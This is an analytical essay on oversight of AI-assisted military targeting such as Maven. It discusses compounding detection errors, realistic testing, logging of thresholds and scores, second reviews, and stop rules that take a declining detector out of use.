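Software doesn't get tired during a long shift, and it reportedly spotted a shepherd far sooner than an analyst did. But because it is consistent, it can make the same mistake about every truck of a certain shape. Analysts may lose sight of a truck and never find out who was in it, whereas radiologists can often order another scan and later learn whether they were right. Unless people also search the video by hand, they won't discover what the software misses.

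Human Rights Watch argues that a person who can't tell how reliable an output is can't properly apply the law to it. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project by the American AI Now Institute, accuses militaries of "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Airwars complains that official assessments of civilian harm don't examine the technology at all.

Critics also worry that errors accumulate along the chain. If a label, a track, a coordinate, a database match and a priority ranking are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. If a reviewer caught half the errors at each step, the figure would rise to 88 per cent. A reviewer who only approves the final result is likely to catch fewer errors, because by then the display shows a named target with precise coordinates and little sign of the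 doubtful detection behind it.

Both sides agree that people should decide, but disagree about whether they do in practice. Data on the time spent on each review, the share of recommendations rejected and the share of approved targets that proved wrong would do much to settle this. The Pentagon appears to have published none of these figures for Maven, so its assurance that people remain in charge is hard to test. Pierson wants to hold commanders accountable for outcomes instead of process. That requires knowing the outcomes, and in Somalia it was often unclear even whom a strike had killed.

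### Testing in each theatre

Testing a detector where it will be used helps catch local failures that tests elsewhere would miss. Maven, for example, was reportedly less successful in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch also argues that data from one war is a poor test of how a system will perform in another.

A force often can't collect footage before a war starts, but it can run the detector for the first days without showing analysts its alerts. Analysts would search as usual, and evaluators would then compare the analysts' findings with the detector's alerts. This would give local figures for false alarms and misses before any alert could influence an attack. However, analysts would have to do without the software's help just when they were busiest.

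Detectors also change. Pierson wants the Pentagon to approve retraining and updates along with the original software, because enemies alter their equipment and camouflage. That is sensible, but a new version may do better in snow and worse in jungle. Testing every version on the same local clips would catch many of these failures within hours.

Someone independent needs to run the tests. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

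### Records for investigators

A useful log would contain the original video, every detection with its score, the model version, the confidence threshold and the other evidence the reviewer saw. It would also record who approved the target, how long they took and whether anyone objected.

The detection threshold is easy to overlook. Suppose a detector gives a child beside a truck a score of 0.55, but the unit has set the threshold at 0.7, so the screen shows no box round the child. If the log contains only what appeared on the screen, investigators will conclude that the software missed the child, and may order a better detector. A log that also recorded the threshold and the scores below it would show that the software had detected the child but the threshold had kept the detection off the screen.

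The cost of storage is a weak reason for not keeping the video. At 5 megabits a second, an hour of footage takes up 2.25 gigabytes. An hour for each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would take up about 29 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Secure storage, backups and higher-quality video would multiply the cost, but it would still be small for an armed force.

The Pentagon already requires similar records in software development. Under an instruction that took effect in September, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction doesn't cover target detection, but it shows that the department considers such records practical.

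Logs are useful after an attack, but the reviewer needs some of the same information beforehand. A coordinate should come with its error estimate, the time of the frame and a link to the video, so that nobody mistakes a rough or old position for an exact, current one.

### A second identification

A second, independent identification can catch a mistake before it passes through the later steps. In the example with 20 reviewers and 1,000 new targets, reviewing every target twice would cut the time for each review from 29 minutes to 14. Commanders might therefore reserve second reviews for the targets where a mistake would be worst, such as people, vehicles with unknown passengers and buildings in towns.

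Two reviewers can also make each other careless. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. Each reviewer should have to record a separate answer, and a disagreement should stop the process until somebody resolves it.

Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could provide a second check by automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. This might have flagged the school at Minab. It wouldn't protect a family in a moving truck, and a building's absence from a public map wouldn't prove that it was military.

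### Stopping when errors rise

A stop rule guards against a detector becoming less accurate during use, perhaps because the weather has changed or the enemy has begun to use decoys. Suppose tests have shown that 60 per cent of alerts are correct. Each day, analysts who can't see the detector's labels could check 100 randomly chosen alerts, and the unit would stop using the detector to propose targets if fewer than 50 were correct.

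| True share of correct alerts | Chance that the rule stops the detector that day |
|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 2% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 30% | Nearly 100% |

The rule detects a collapse immediately but may take a few days to detect a moderate decline. Checking more alerts would shorten that delay but take more of the analysts' time.

This rule would not reveal a rise in misses, because it samples only alerts. Analysts would also have to search some footage unaided. If two vehicles in 2,000 are real targets, analysts would have to look at about 50,000 vehicles to find 50 targets. A unit would therefore probably need to stage targets or use old footage in which it already knows where the targets are.

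If analysts stop using the software to find targets and return to finding them themselves, it could still warn of people near a target. The commander waiting for targets will be under pressure to resume automated targeting early, so someone outside the command who has seen the new test results should make that decision.
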